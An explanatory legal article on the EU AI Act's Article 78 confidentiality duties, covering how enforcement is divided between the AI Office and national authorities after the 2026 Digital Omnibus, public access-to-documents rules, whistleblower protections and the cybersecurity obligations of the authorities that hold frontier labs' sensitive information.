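# Confidentiality duties under the EU AI Act and its distributed enforcement

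## The AI Act's enforcers and the information they may hold

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages over several years. It applies to any company that places an AI product on the EU market, wherever the company is based, including the American developers of the most capable models.

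Public authorities checking whether companies comply with the AI Act can obtain documents, data and technical access that the companies would normally keep to themselves. Article 78 requires the authorities to keep this material confidential. The European Commission and the 27 member states share enforcement, so more than one authority can hold a company's information. Where the information goes first depends on who enforces which rule. EU lawmakers changed that division of responsibilities in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

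### Models and systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024, a plain-text copy of the original law). Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

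Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is an essential component of an AI system, but it needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one, according to the Act's preamble as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The provider of either is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

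Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The leading companies in this group are the frontier labs. The rules for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The Act bans a few uses, imposes heavy documentation duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and imposes light duties or none on most others.

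The line between an AI model and an AI system is less clear in engineering than in law. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It traced most official definitions back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and concluded that the OECD's successive wordings had made the ambiguity worse. It also noted that when somebody modifies a product, it can be unclear whether the change affects the model or only the parts around it, and therefore whose duties apply. A filter that screens a chatbot's answers is a plausible example, because it sits outside the model but the lab may rely on it to argue that the model's risks are acceptable.

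AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little human supervision, make the distinction even harder to apply. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and that this could delay intervention. The problem seems smaller when a lab builds an agent on its own model, because one authority now normally supervises both. It remains when one company supplies the model and another builds the agent.

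### Who enforces which rules

Under activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, the Commission has "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", which covers general-purpose AI models, and must entrust this work to the AI Office. Lawmakers chose this arrangement to make the best use of expertise concentrated at Union level, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. A national authority that needs action on a model can ask the Commission to use its powers.

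Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale, enforce the rules for AI systems unless an exception applies. Marcelin cites researchers who think this decentralised pattern is still dominant in the Act and see a risk of uneven enforcement between countries. But Marcelin's note dates from March 2026, four months before the Omnibus enlarged the main exception.

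Before July 2026, Article 75 gave the AI Office powers to monitor and supervise a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The old wording, shown struck out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not make those powers exclusive. Under the new wording, published in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or from another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that constitute or form part of a very large online platform or search engine, a status the Commission gives under the Digital Services Act to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

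The first group has four exceptions. National authorities keep the following systems even when a lab builds them on its own model:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and cars;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, in so far as Article 74(6) covers them;
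- systems for the administration of justice.

The exclusive competence also leaves out most of a lab's customers. It covers a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A retailer that uses a lab's chatbot therefore answers to a national authority for its own conduct. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that the EU institutions use.

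When a lab sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both, and no national authority has its own case against the lab. If an unrelated software firm buys access to the same model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. If the national investigation stalls because the authority lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for that information. If the lab puts its model into a medical device, the device is again supervised at the national level.

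The Omnibus moved most of a frontier lab's direct dealings about its own products to the Commission. But information can still pass from the Commission to national bodies through the existing channels, and the Omnibus added some new ones.

### The bodies involved

Under Article 3(47), the AI Office is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to it in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore holds any document that the AI Office receives.

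Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. For high-risk systems, Article 74 entitles it to full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where its tasks require this. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess the system's conformity and has found audits of the data and documentation insufficient. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that examine AI systems, but does not examine the systems itself.

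Those organisations are the notified bodies, independent testers that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Many are private companies, and they are used even in the centralised part of the scheme. When a lab's own high-risk system falls under the AI Office and needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it but must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf.

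With two roles in each of 27 countries, there are at least 54 roles to fill, although a country may give both to one body or split market surveillance among several. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 Marcelin found single points of contact for only eight countries on the Commission's list. It was therefore still unclear how many national bodies might eventually hold sensitive information.

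The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each member state. It coordinates the national authorities and gives advice but has no enforcement powers. The scientific panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects to advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. Companies, civil society groups and academics offer technical expertise through an advisory forum.

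Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, obtain the documentation they need for their mandates. Since the Omnibus, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. They keep any power that other laws give them to approach companies directly.

### When the powers take effect

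The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for a year, but it was already receiving information from providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which the AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and discussed how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of those providers had also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 through which they can show compliance.

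The Commission's enforcement powers over models started on 2 August 2026. Its exclusive competence over the two groups of systems took effect the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about the safety and security of models, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

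Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a longer grace period. The Act applies to them from 2 August 2027 (European Commission, 2025), and the Omnibus did not change that date. Labs replace their leading models quickly, so this exemption probably covers few of the models with the most valuable secrets.

The main requirements for high-risk systems come later still. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products such as medical devices. National authorities can already enforce other parts of the Act, including the bans on certain practices in force since February 2025. But the documentation duties that would bring them the most technical files have not yet begun, so any assessment of how they handle such files is for now partly a forecast.

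### Information about a model and the model itself

Authorities might hold material ranging from public documents to the model itself. The table lists it from least to most sensitive. The order is a judgement about the harm a theft could do, as the Act does not rank the material. The last column is an inference from what each kind of material contains.

| Type of information | What it contains | Relation to the model | What a thief would gain |
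| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published summaries | The public summary of training content and other material the provider releases | About the model | Nothing, since anyone can read them |
| Technical documentation | Design, size, training method, data sources, computing power | About the model | A rival's shortcut: which choices the lab made and roughly what they cost |
| Risk assessments | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards and their known gaps | About the model | A guide to which harmful tasks the model does well and where its safeguards are weak |
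| Descriptions of security measures | How the lab stores the model, who can reach it, how it detects intruders | About the lab's defences | Help in planning a break-in at the lab |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, the cause, the people affected, the repair | About the model or the lab | A working method of attack or misuse, if the flaw is still open |
| Live model access | An account or connection for testing, possibly with fewer safeguards than the public version | Use of the model | The model's abilities for as long as the connection lasts, and answers with which to train an imitation |
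| Source code | The programs that train or run the model or system | Part of the means to build or run it | The lab's methods in usable form, and a chance to search for flaws |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | The model itself | A copy to run without the lab's permission and to strip of safeguards |

Most of these rows cover information about a model. A thief who reads a lab's technical documentation learns how the lab built its model but still needs the data, computing power and engineers to build another. If he steals the weights, he can run the model itself on suitable hardware and software without repeating the training, and the lab cannot take it back. Stolen live access gives him nearly as much, but the lab or the authority can shut off the account once somebody notices the theft.

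The order of the middle rows is debatable. An incident report about a flaw that the lab repaired last year may be less useful to an attacker than a current risk assessment. Descriptions of security measures also become less useful as the lab changes its defences, but current ones should rank high because they can help a thief reach the weights even if no authority has ever held a copy. The table leaves out data sets because they vary too much to rank. A collection of public web pages is of little use to a thief, while a stolen set of hospital records could harm thousands of patients.

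A holder of a piece of information is any body or person that has a copy of it or can open it. The information's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could reach it. If only the lab holds a document, an attacker has to get it from the lab or from someone the lab trusts, but each additional holder, such as the Commission, a national authority or an outside expert, gives the attacker another possible source. This is the basis for the claim that Europe's distributed enforcement exposes a lab's secrets to more attack than the lab faces alone. Whether the claim is right depends on which information in the table leaves the lab, how many holders receive it, and whether they guard it better or worse than the lab does.

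## What Article 78 requires to be kept confidential

Article 78 requires everyone who helps to apply the AI Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain in doing so. The Digital Omnibus did not change the article's wording, which is identical in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act and in the original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. But the Omnibus changed neighbouring articles, so the duty now covers more exchanges between authorities.

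*Recital 167* of the Act presents the duty as a condition of "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at Union and national level. The Court of Justice of the European Union had explained this reasoning more fully in *Baumeister* (2018), a case about Germany's financial supervisor. It said that supervision works only if companies and authorities can trust that confidential information will stay confidential, and that without this trust the information may not flow smoothly.

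### Who must keep the information confidential, and why

The confidentiality duty in Article 78(1) applies to the Commission, the market surveillance authorities, the notified bodies and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this ...". The Act does not define "involved", but the phrase plausibly covers a member of the scientific panel, a consultant who tests a model for the AI Office, and a contractor who runs a national authority's document system. Article 77(4) expressly extends the duty to the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

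Article 78 covers information about AI models, although Article 78(2) mentions only "the risk posed by AI systems". Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply Article 78 to any information that anyone obtains under the duties of model providers. As worded, Article 53(7) even covers a software firm that receives technical information from a lab in order to build on the lab's model.

Article 78 does not bind a journalist who receives a leaked file, because the journalist is not applying the Act, although trade-secret or criminal law might. A lab's employees owe a duty of confidentiality mainly to the lab, under their contracts.

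Holders must protect five interests "in particular":

- **Intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code.** A lab's training method belongs here.
- **The effective implementation of the Act**, especially inspections, investigations and audits. If the AI Office's private test questions leaked, a lab could train its model to pass them.
- **Public and national security.** A risk assessment may describe how a model helped testers with a step towards a biological weapon.
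- **Criminal and administrative proceedings.** Early publication of evidence could warn a suspect or prejudice a case.
- **Classified information**, under EU or national rules.

The words "in particular" mean that the list is not exhaustive. Only the first interest is mainly the company's own, so a lab cannot waive the whole duty by agreeing to publication. An authority might still have to withhold the passage about biological weapons.

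Article 78 lists source code but not model weights. Secret weights would still qualify as a trade secret in most cases, but weights that a company has put online for anyone to download are no longer confidential.

### Passing information to other authorities

Information covered by Article 78 can still be shared beyond the body that first obtained it. Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality duty does not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission, the member states and the notified bodies to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Nor does it affect any obligation to provide information under a member state's criminal law.

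An authority needs a basis elsewhere in the law to send a lab's document to another country, because this paragraph creates no new right to share. Once it has that basis, it cannot refuse merely because the document is confidential. The recipient has the same duty of confidentiality, since it is also applying the Act. Warnings are harder to fit into this scheme because some are useful only if the public hears them. An authority that warns users about a flaw in a chatbot may have to reveal something about the flaw, and Article 78 does not specify how much detail is acceptable.

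Article 78(5) lets information leave the EU. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries on three conditions:

- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

The article does not define "adequate" or require anyone to ask or inform the lab first. Because it mentions member states as well as the Commission, it seems to allow each of the 27 governments to make its own arrangements. It limits the recipients to "regulatory authorities". Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers, so it is doubtful whether it would qualify.

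### The laws behind the duty

Article 78 requires holders to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". Much of the detail therefore comes from other laws, and which laws apply depends on who holds the document.

The Commission's duty of confidentiality starts with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids members of the EU institutions, members of committees, and officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The prohibition continues after they leave their posts. Article 17 of the EU Staff Regulations similarly forbids officials from disclosing without authorisation what they learn in the course of duty, unless the information is already public.

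The treaty does not say exactly what professional secrecy covers. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006), a competition case, the EU's lower court set three conditions for information to qualify. Only a limited number of people may know the information, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm to the person who supplied it or to others, and the interests that disclosure would harm must objectively deserve protection. The last condition matters for AI oversight because a lab may suffer serious harm if the public learns that it broke the law, but its interest in hiding the infringement does not obviously deserve protection.

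Staff of a national authority are instead bound by their own country's official secrecy law. If the AI Office forwards a lab's document to the German and Swedish authorities, each of the three copies is covered by a different set of secrecy rules.

### Business information, trade secrets and classified information

Article 78 uses three terms that people easily confuse. The AI Act does not define confidential business information, so the description in the table draws on *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* and *Baumeister*. Article 2 of Directive (EU) 2016/943, the EU's trade-secrets law, defines a trade secret. Information becomes classified through a formal decision by a public authority.

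| Term | What qualifies | Who decides | Does a lab's security plan qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential business information | Information that is not public and whose disclosure would harm a legitimate interest | The authority that holds it, subject to review by a court | Yes |
| Trade secret | Information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret | The company makes the claim, and a court settles any dispute | Very probably |
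| Classified information | Information that an authority has marked at an official secrecy level because disclosure could harm the EU or a member state | The authority that creates the document | No, unless an authority classifies it |

Publishing a lab's security plan would help a thief, so the plan is confidential business information. Under the preamble to the trade-secrets directive, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business interests or ability to compete. That would cover a security plan, even though the lab would never sell it. The plan should therefore count as a trade secret if the lab also restricts access to it.

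The plan is still not classified. A company's own "top secret" stamp has no effect under the EU's rules on classified information, which apply only when an authority assigns one of four levels, from "EU Restricted" to "EU Top Secret". The Commission could classify its own analysis of the plan if disclosure could harm the Union or a member state. Without classification, the special rules on clearance and storage do not apply, even though theft of the plan could do more damage than theft of many classified documents.

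### A request to the Commission

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to access documents that the EU institutions hold, including documents received from companies. A journalist in Paris could therefore ask the Commission for a lab's security plan.

The Commission would almost certainly refuse. Article 4(2) of the regulation requires refusal if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of inspections and investigations, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Article 4(1)(a) protects public security without that override. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the institutions, accepts that they have wide discretion in applying this exception. If the answer is not clear from the document itself, the Commission must consult the lab. It must also release any part that no exception covers, so a request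 for a lab's risk assessment might produce a heavily redacted copy.

In principle the Commission must examine each document and explain how disclosure would do harm, but it often relies on a general presumption that a whole category is confidential. The applicant must then rebut that presumption without having seen the documents. The EU courts have accepted such presumptions for state aid, mergers and competition cases, among others. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, calls them "legally problematic" and argues that they let the Commission keep a large part of its key activities out of public view.

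The Commission extended this approach in December 2024. According to *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, by the campaign group Privacy International, the Commission's new internal rules presume that files under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act are confidential, although no court had approved a presumption for either law. The group had already encountered the older presumptions in 2024, when it asked for documents from merger cases and the Commission refused all of them, including some about the group's own communications with the Commission.

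Privacy International reports that the Commission also refuses access to several other kinds of investigation file without individual assessment while the work is under way, even where the courts have not yet recognised a presumption. It does not list AI Act files among these new categories, but they are a likely candidate. An applicant who wanted a lab's file could argue that the AI Act creates no presumption of its own, and the outcome would probably depend on a new judgment.

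### The same request to a national authority

Regulation 1049/2001 does not govern requests to national authorities, but it does require a member state that receives a request for a document originating from an EU institution to consult that institution, unless it is clear whether the document should be disclosed. This would cover the AI Office's own analysis of a model. A lab's security plan originates from the lab, so the rule may not apply to it even if the member state got its copy from an EU institution. National law governs the rest and can differ widely, as it does between Germany and Sweden.

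Germany's federal access law, in the version the Court of Justice quoted in *Baumeister*, entitles everyone to official information unless it is covered by a statutory duty of confidentiality or by professional or official secrecy. Article 78 could itself be such a duty, because an EU regulation applies directly in Germany. The access law also protects business secrets separately, allowing access only with the company's consent. A request for the security plan should therefore fail on both grounds. But a German authority cannot necessarily withhold a whole file. BaFin, the financial supervisor that lost the central argument in *Baumeister*, tells its staff to judge confidentiality document by document as a rule.

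Sweden's parliament, Sveriges riksdag, explains that the constitution gives everyone a right to see official documents, and that any restriction must appear in a precise provision of the secrecy act or of a law to which that act refers. A general reference to confidentiality fits that system poorly. A government inquiry, Utredningen om AI-förordningen (2025), therefore proposed new secrecy provisions for AI supervision, including a duty of silence for private individuals who take part in official test environments known as regulatory sandboxes.

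The Swedish newspaper publishers' association, Tidningsutgivarna, opposed most of these provisions in *Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026). One provision would keep reports of serious AI incidents secret for up to 40 years, unless it is clear that disclosure would neither harm the provider's future business nor defeat the purpose of its corrective measures. The publishers said that in their experience such a test amounts to absolute secrecy, and asked that reports instead be public unless harm is likely.

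Swedish law also protects people, including public employees, who give information to the media for publication, and German law has no close counterpart. The protection has exceptions, and it does not generally allow an official to hand over the secret document itself. An official in Stockholm might therefore be free to tell a reporter about something that a colleague in Brussels could not disclose. In *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), Sweden's Chancellor of Justice objected that the inquiry had not properly analysed how its secrecy rules would interact with this protection.

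The Swedish provisions were still proposals when these two bodies commented in February 2026. EU law takes precedence over national law, so Sweden could not simply publish what Article 78 protects. But Article 78 refers to national law for part of its content, and it is unclear how far that reference lets one country be more open than another.

### Whistleblowers

Article 78(1)(a) protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the trade-secrets directive. Under Article 5, a trade-secret claim fails in four situations. The most relevant is when a person reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The others are the exercise of freedom of expression (including media freedom), workers' disclosures to their representatives, and the protection of another legitimate interest that the law recognises.

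An engineer who discovers that her lab removed an alarming test result from the risk assessment it sent to the AI Office can report this through the Office's whistleblower tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the tool as an anonymous inbox for people with a professional connection to a provider. The AI Office can ask her follow-up questions without learning who she is. Article 78 covers the documents she sends like any others, so her report gets the information to a regulator without making it public.

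Someone who reports an infringement of the AI Act to a newspaper needs more protection than someone who reports it to the authorities. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements. The directive generally protects public disclosure only if the person has already reported the matter and the authorities failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions counts as lawful under trade-secret law.

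An AI Office official who leaks the same risk assessment is in a weaker position. The exception in Article 78(1)(a) applies only to the first of the five interests, so the leak might still breach the duty by disrupting an investigation or endangering security. The Staff Regulations protect officials who report wrongdoing to certain EU bodies, but do not give the same protection to those who go straight to the press. How these rules would combine with the Article 78 exception is uncertain, and a court might also have to weigh the official's freedom of expression.

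### Old documents

Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix, a German investment firm that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. He asked BaFin, the German financial supervisor, for its audit reports and correspondence about the firm, and BaFin refused. In *Baumeister*, the Court of Justice held that a supervisor's file is not confidential as a whole. Under the finance directive that applied, information was confidential only if it was not public and its disclosure was likely to harm the company, a third party or the system of supervision.

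The Court added that an authority must judge confidentiality when it receives the request, regardless of how the information was labelled when it arrived. Business secrets that are at least five years old normally count as historical and lose their protection. A company can rebut this by showing that the information is still an essential part of its commercial position.

*Handle with Care* (2019), an article about the judgment, argues that the ruling has implications beyond finance. The ruling is probably a good guide to Article 78, but it does not settle how Article 78 should be read. The Court gave "confidential information" one meaning throughout the EU partly because the finance directive did not refer to national law for its definition, whereas Article 78 does refer to national law. Even under the finance directive, member states could choose to keep entire supervisory files secret.

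If the five-year rule applies, a document about how a frontier lab trained a model in 2026 would normally lose its protection as a business secret in 2031, when that model will probably be obsolete. The lab could still protect a method that its newer models use. The rule also doesn't cover information that is confidential for non-commercial reasons, such as a supervisor's methods. By the same logic, test results that explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous should stay secret for as long as the danger lasts. Some old files will no longer exist, because Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete data they no longer need.

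### Secrecy and public scrutiny

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a 2025 post on Oxford University's law faculty blogs, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that Article 78 lets companies use trade secrets to avoid scrutiny. He says it sets a high threshold for regulators, who may obtain only what is "strictly necessary", while a company can often delay them just by asserting confidentiality. He wants companies to have to prove within 30 days that disclosure would cause a specific harm, and he wants regulators to have secure facilities where experts can examine algorithms.

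Part of Gauci's argument rests on words that are not in the Act. He quotes Article 78 as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". The closest provision is Article 78(1)(b), which lists effective implementation of the Act as one of the interests that confidentiality should protect. He also quotes the article as referring to "Union and national law on confidentiality", where the Act has "Union or national law". The words "strictly necessary" do appear in Article 78(2), but they limit what an authority may request, not when it may release information it already holds.

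Article 78 governs what a regulator does with a company's documents after receiving them. It does not entitle the company to withhold a document from the regulator because it contains trade secrets. Gauci faults the Act for failing to distinguish disclosure to the public from confidential disclosure to authorities, but Article 78 assumes that authorities receive confidential material. His main precedent, the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, likewise requires a company that claims an explanation of an automated decision would reveal trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests.

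The AI Office has already used its powers to see such material. Its August 2026 requests for information covered security against physical, human and AI-related threats, as well as independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. For the AI systems it supervises, the Omnibus also lets the AI Office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that defies a formal decision ordering it to provide information.

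Gauci's argument about procedure is stronger. A company can still dispute whether a request is "strictly necessary", and Article 78 sets no deadline for resolving the dispute. An implementing regulation has partly closed this gap since he wrote. It has been in force since 10 August 2026 and covers technical access to models and the protection of confidential information in Commission proceedings, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. It does not help a national authority with few technical staff challenge a company's claims about a high-risk system.

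The criticism is strongest when it concerns the public. A regulator can read a lab's full risk assessment, but an outside researcher usually cannot, and so has little way to tell whether the regulator accepted a weak one. The Omnibus provides a partial check for systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. Article 75d(4) requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on infringements and binding commitments, including the parties' names, the main content and any penalties, while protecting confidential information. If the AI Office looks into a system but never opens formal proceedings, it has no decision to publish under that provision.

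## How well authorities must protect what they hold, and who answers for a leak

Article 78(2) adds three duties to the general duty of confidentiality. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must put in place "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. Article 70(4) separately requires national market surveillance and notifying authorities to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity".

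The security duties cover fewer people than the duty of confidentiality, because Article 78(2) mentions only "authorities". Read literally, it requires the AI Office to secure its servers but does not require a professor who advises the Office to secure her laptop. A court might still find that her duty of confidentiality requires this, since nobody can keep information confidential on an unprotected laptop. The AI Office can also set security conditions when it appoints her. Article 78(2) does not mention notified bodies either, but Article 31 requires them to meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements" and to have written procedures for keeping information confidential.

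### Requesting less data and deleting it sooner

The authority is the first to judge what is strictly necessary. Article 75a(3), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, makes this judgment easier to contest when the AI Office supervises an AI system. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and specify the information required. A company can decline a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be correct. If the AI Office issues a formal decision instead, the company must answer but can ask the Court of Justice to review it.

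In competition law, the EU courts have given the Commission wide discretion over what information it can demand. In case C-36/92 P, the Court of Justice of the European Union (1994) considered whether a Dutch electricity company had to hand over a gas purchase contract. It treated information as "necessary" if the Commission could legitimately see a connection between its request and the suspected infringement. The word "strictly" in the AI Act suggests a tighter test, but how much tighter is unclear.

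Authorities can also check some material without taking a copy. Article 74(12) lets market surveillance authorities examine a high-risk system's documentation and data sets remotely, subject to security safeguards. Article 75a(6) lets the AI Office order a company to retain documents, so the evidence stays there until the Office needs it. A lab could argue that a copy is not strictly necessary when an official can read the document on the lab's screen. The AI Office could answer that it needs its own copy of any document it may have to produce in court, because the company might alter or lose the original.

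The deletion duty has no fixed deadline, and an enforcement file can remain useful for years. Under Article 75c(8), the AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to penalise it, and another five years to enforce a final decision. It could therefore justify keeping evidence about a chatbot for a decade, even if the lab retired the underlying model after one year. But it would struggle to justify keeping a document that turned out to be irrelevant.

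Authorities must delete data "in accordance with applicable Union or national law", but archive laws may require them to keep it. Sweden's archive law, for example, generally requires public bodies to preserve official documents unless a specific rule allows their destruction. As with Sweden's secrecy rules, the reference to national law makes it unclear when Article 78 would override such a requirement.

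An authority that deletes a document does not have to tell the company or ask other authorities to delete the copies it sent them. Each recipient holds its copy for its own purpose, so each has its own deletion date. The duty to delete covers "data collected", which may not include an authority's own analysis, even if the analysis quotes the most sensitive passages of a lab's document.

### Cybersecurity without a technical standard

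The Act does not explain what "adequate and effective" cybersecurity involves. It names no technical standard for authorities, requires no outside audit, and does not require authorities to be certified before they receive a lab's documents. The closest it comes to a check is Article 70, which requires governments to give their authorities enough staff, money and infrastructure, including staff who understand cybersecurity. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on these authorities' financial and human resources, but the report need not cover how the authorities store files.

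There are reasons to keep the wording general, since a detailed standard would soon be out of date and an authority that handles complaints about chatbots does not need the same defences as one that holds a frontier lab's security plan. But the Act doesn't say which attackers an authority should be able to withstand. Measures that are adequate against a careless employee or an ordinary criminal may be useless against a foreign intelligence service. A lab that has to submit a document therefore cannot tell from the Act how well the recipient will protect it.

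Other EU rules supply much of the missing detail for the Commission, and so for the AI Office. Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 entered into force on 7 January 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841* (2023). The final text from the Council of the European Union (2023) requires every EU institution to use multifactor authentication as a norm, encrypt data, look for malware and spyware, and train its staff. Institutions must also move towards "zero trust", a design in which a network keeps checking users and devices that are already inside it. The same rules cover cloud services and outsourced systems.

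The regulation is weaker on outside checks. Each institution must assess the maturity of its defences at least every two years, but needs help from an outside specialist only "where appropriate". The same words qualify the requirement for security audits. The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board monitors compliance, but it consists mostly of representatives of the institutions it monitors, including the Commission, which also provides the secretariat. The board may discuss the results of an institution's assessment only if that institution explicitly consents. The articles on these assessments give no access to a company whose documents the institution holds.

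The regulation largely exempts systems that handle classified information, which have stricter rules. A lab's security plan is not classified, so it normally stays on the Commission's ordinary systems, where the Commission's internal security decisions also apply. Decision 2017/46, which covers the security of the Commission's information systems, expressly includes business information protected by professional secrecy in its definitions, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Professional secrecy*. Decision 2015/443 has a category called "sensitive non-classified information", which staff may release only to people who need to know it. A lab's security plan should fit this category. But a need to know is a weaker requirement than a security clearance, which involves a government background check.

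### National authorities and the NIS2 Directive

The closest equivalent for national authorities is the NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), the EU's general cybersecurity law for important services and public administration. It takes effect mainly through the national laws that implement it. It covers central-government bodies of any size, and regional bodies if disruption of their services could significantly affect society or the economy. Countries can choose to include local bodies.

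A market surveillance authority that belongs to central government should therefore normally be covered. The directive excludes bodies that work in law enforcement, but its preamble explains that regulatory powers alone do not put a body in that group. Several other holders of information under the AI Act may be outside it:

- **Central banks.** The directive excludes them, although in some countries, including Ireland, the central bank supervises financial firms and has a role under the AI Act.
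- **Bodies that protect fundamental rights.** Whether an equality body or an ombudsman is covered depends on how national law classifies it. An ombudsman that forms part of parliament is probably outside.
- **Private notified bodies.** They are covered only if they also work in a sector that the directive lists.

These bodies may still have good security for other reasons. Where NIS2 does apply, it requires risk analysis, access controls, supply-chain security and plans for handling incidents. Its supervisors can inspect and audit central-government bodies, which is more than the AI Act provides. Each country decides whether its public bodies can face fines.

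Many countries missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for implementing the directive. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states for not reporting full implementation. Germany's law took effect in December 2025 and Sweden's in January 2026. Austria set its law to start on 1 October 2026, while France, Ireland and Spain had not finished theirs by the start of 2026. In several countries, the rules were less than a year old or not yet in force when the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026.

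Implementing NIS2 late does not always mean weak protection. Spain's public bodies already had to follow a national security framework that requires an audit at least every two years for all but the least sensitive systems. A country can implement NIS2 on time and then give its AI authority too few security staff to comply with it. Whether a country has implemented NIS2 is therefore a poor guide to actual security, although it shows which authorities another body has the power to inspect.

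### The stricter rule for police documents

Article 78(3) of the AI Act sets a more specific rule for high-risk systems used for biometrics, law enforcement, and migration, asylum and border control. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of such a system, the technical documentation must remain on that authority's premises. Only market surveillance staff with the appropriate security clearance may read it.

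The rule does not apply to the documentation of a facial-recognition system that the police buy from a company selling it under its own name, because the company is then the provider. Where the rule does apply, it still allows some copying, because market surveillance authorities can ask either to see the documentation immediately or to obtain a copy. Their staff need clearance to read the copy, but Article 78(3) contains no rule on where they must store it.

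Article 78(3) also covers information that authorities have exchanged in confidence about such systems when police or immigration authorities use them. If disclosing it would endanger public or national security, an authority must first consult both the national authority that supplied it and the body using the system.

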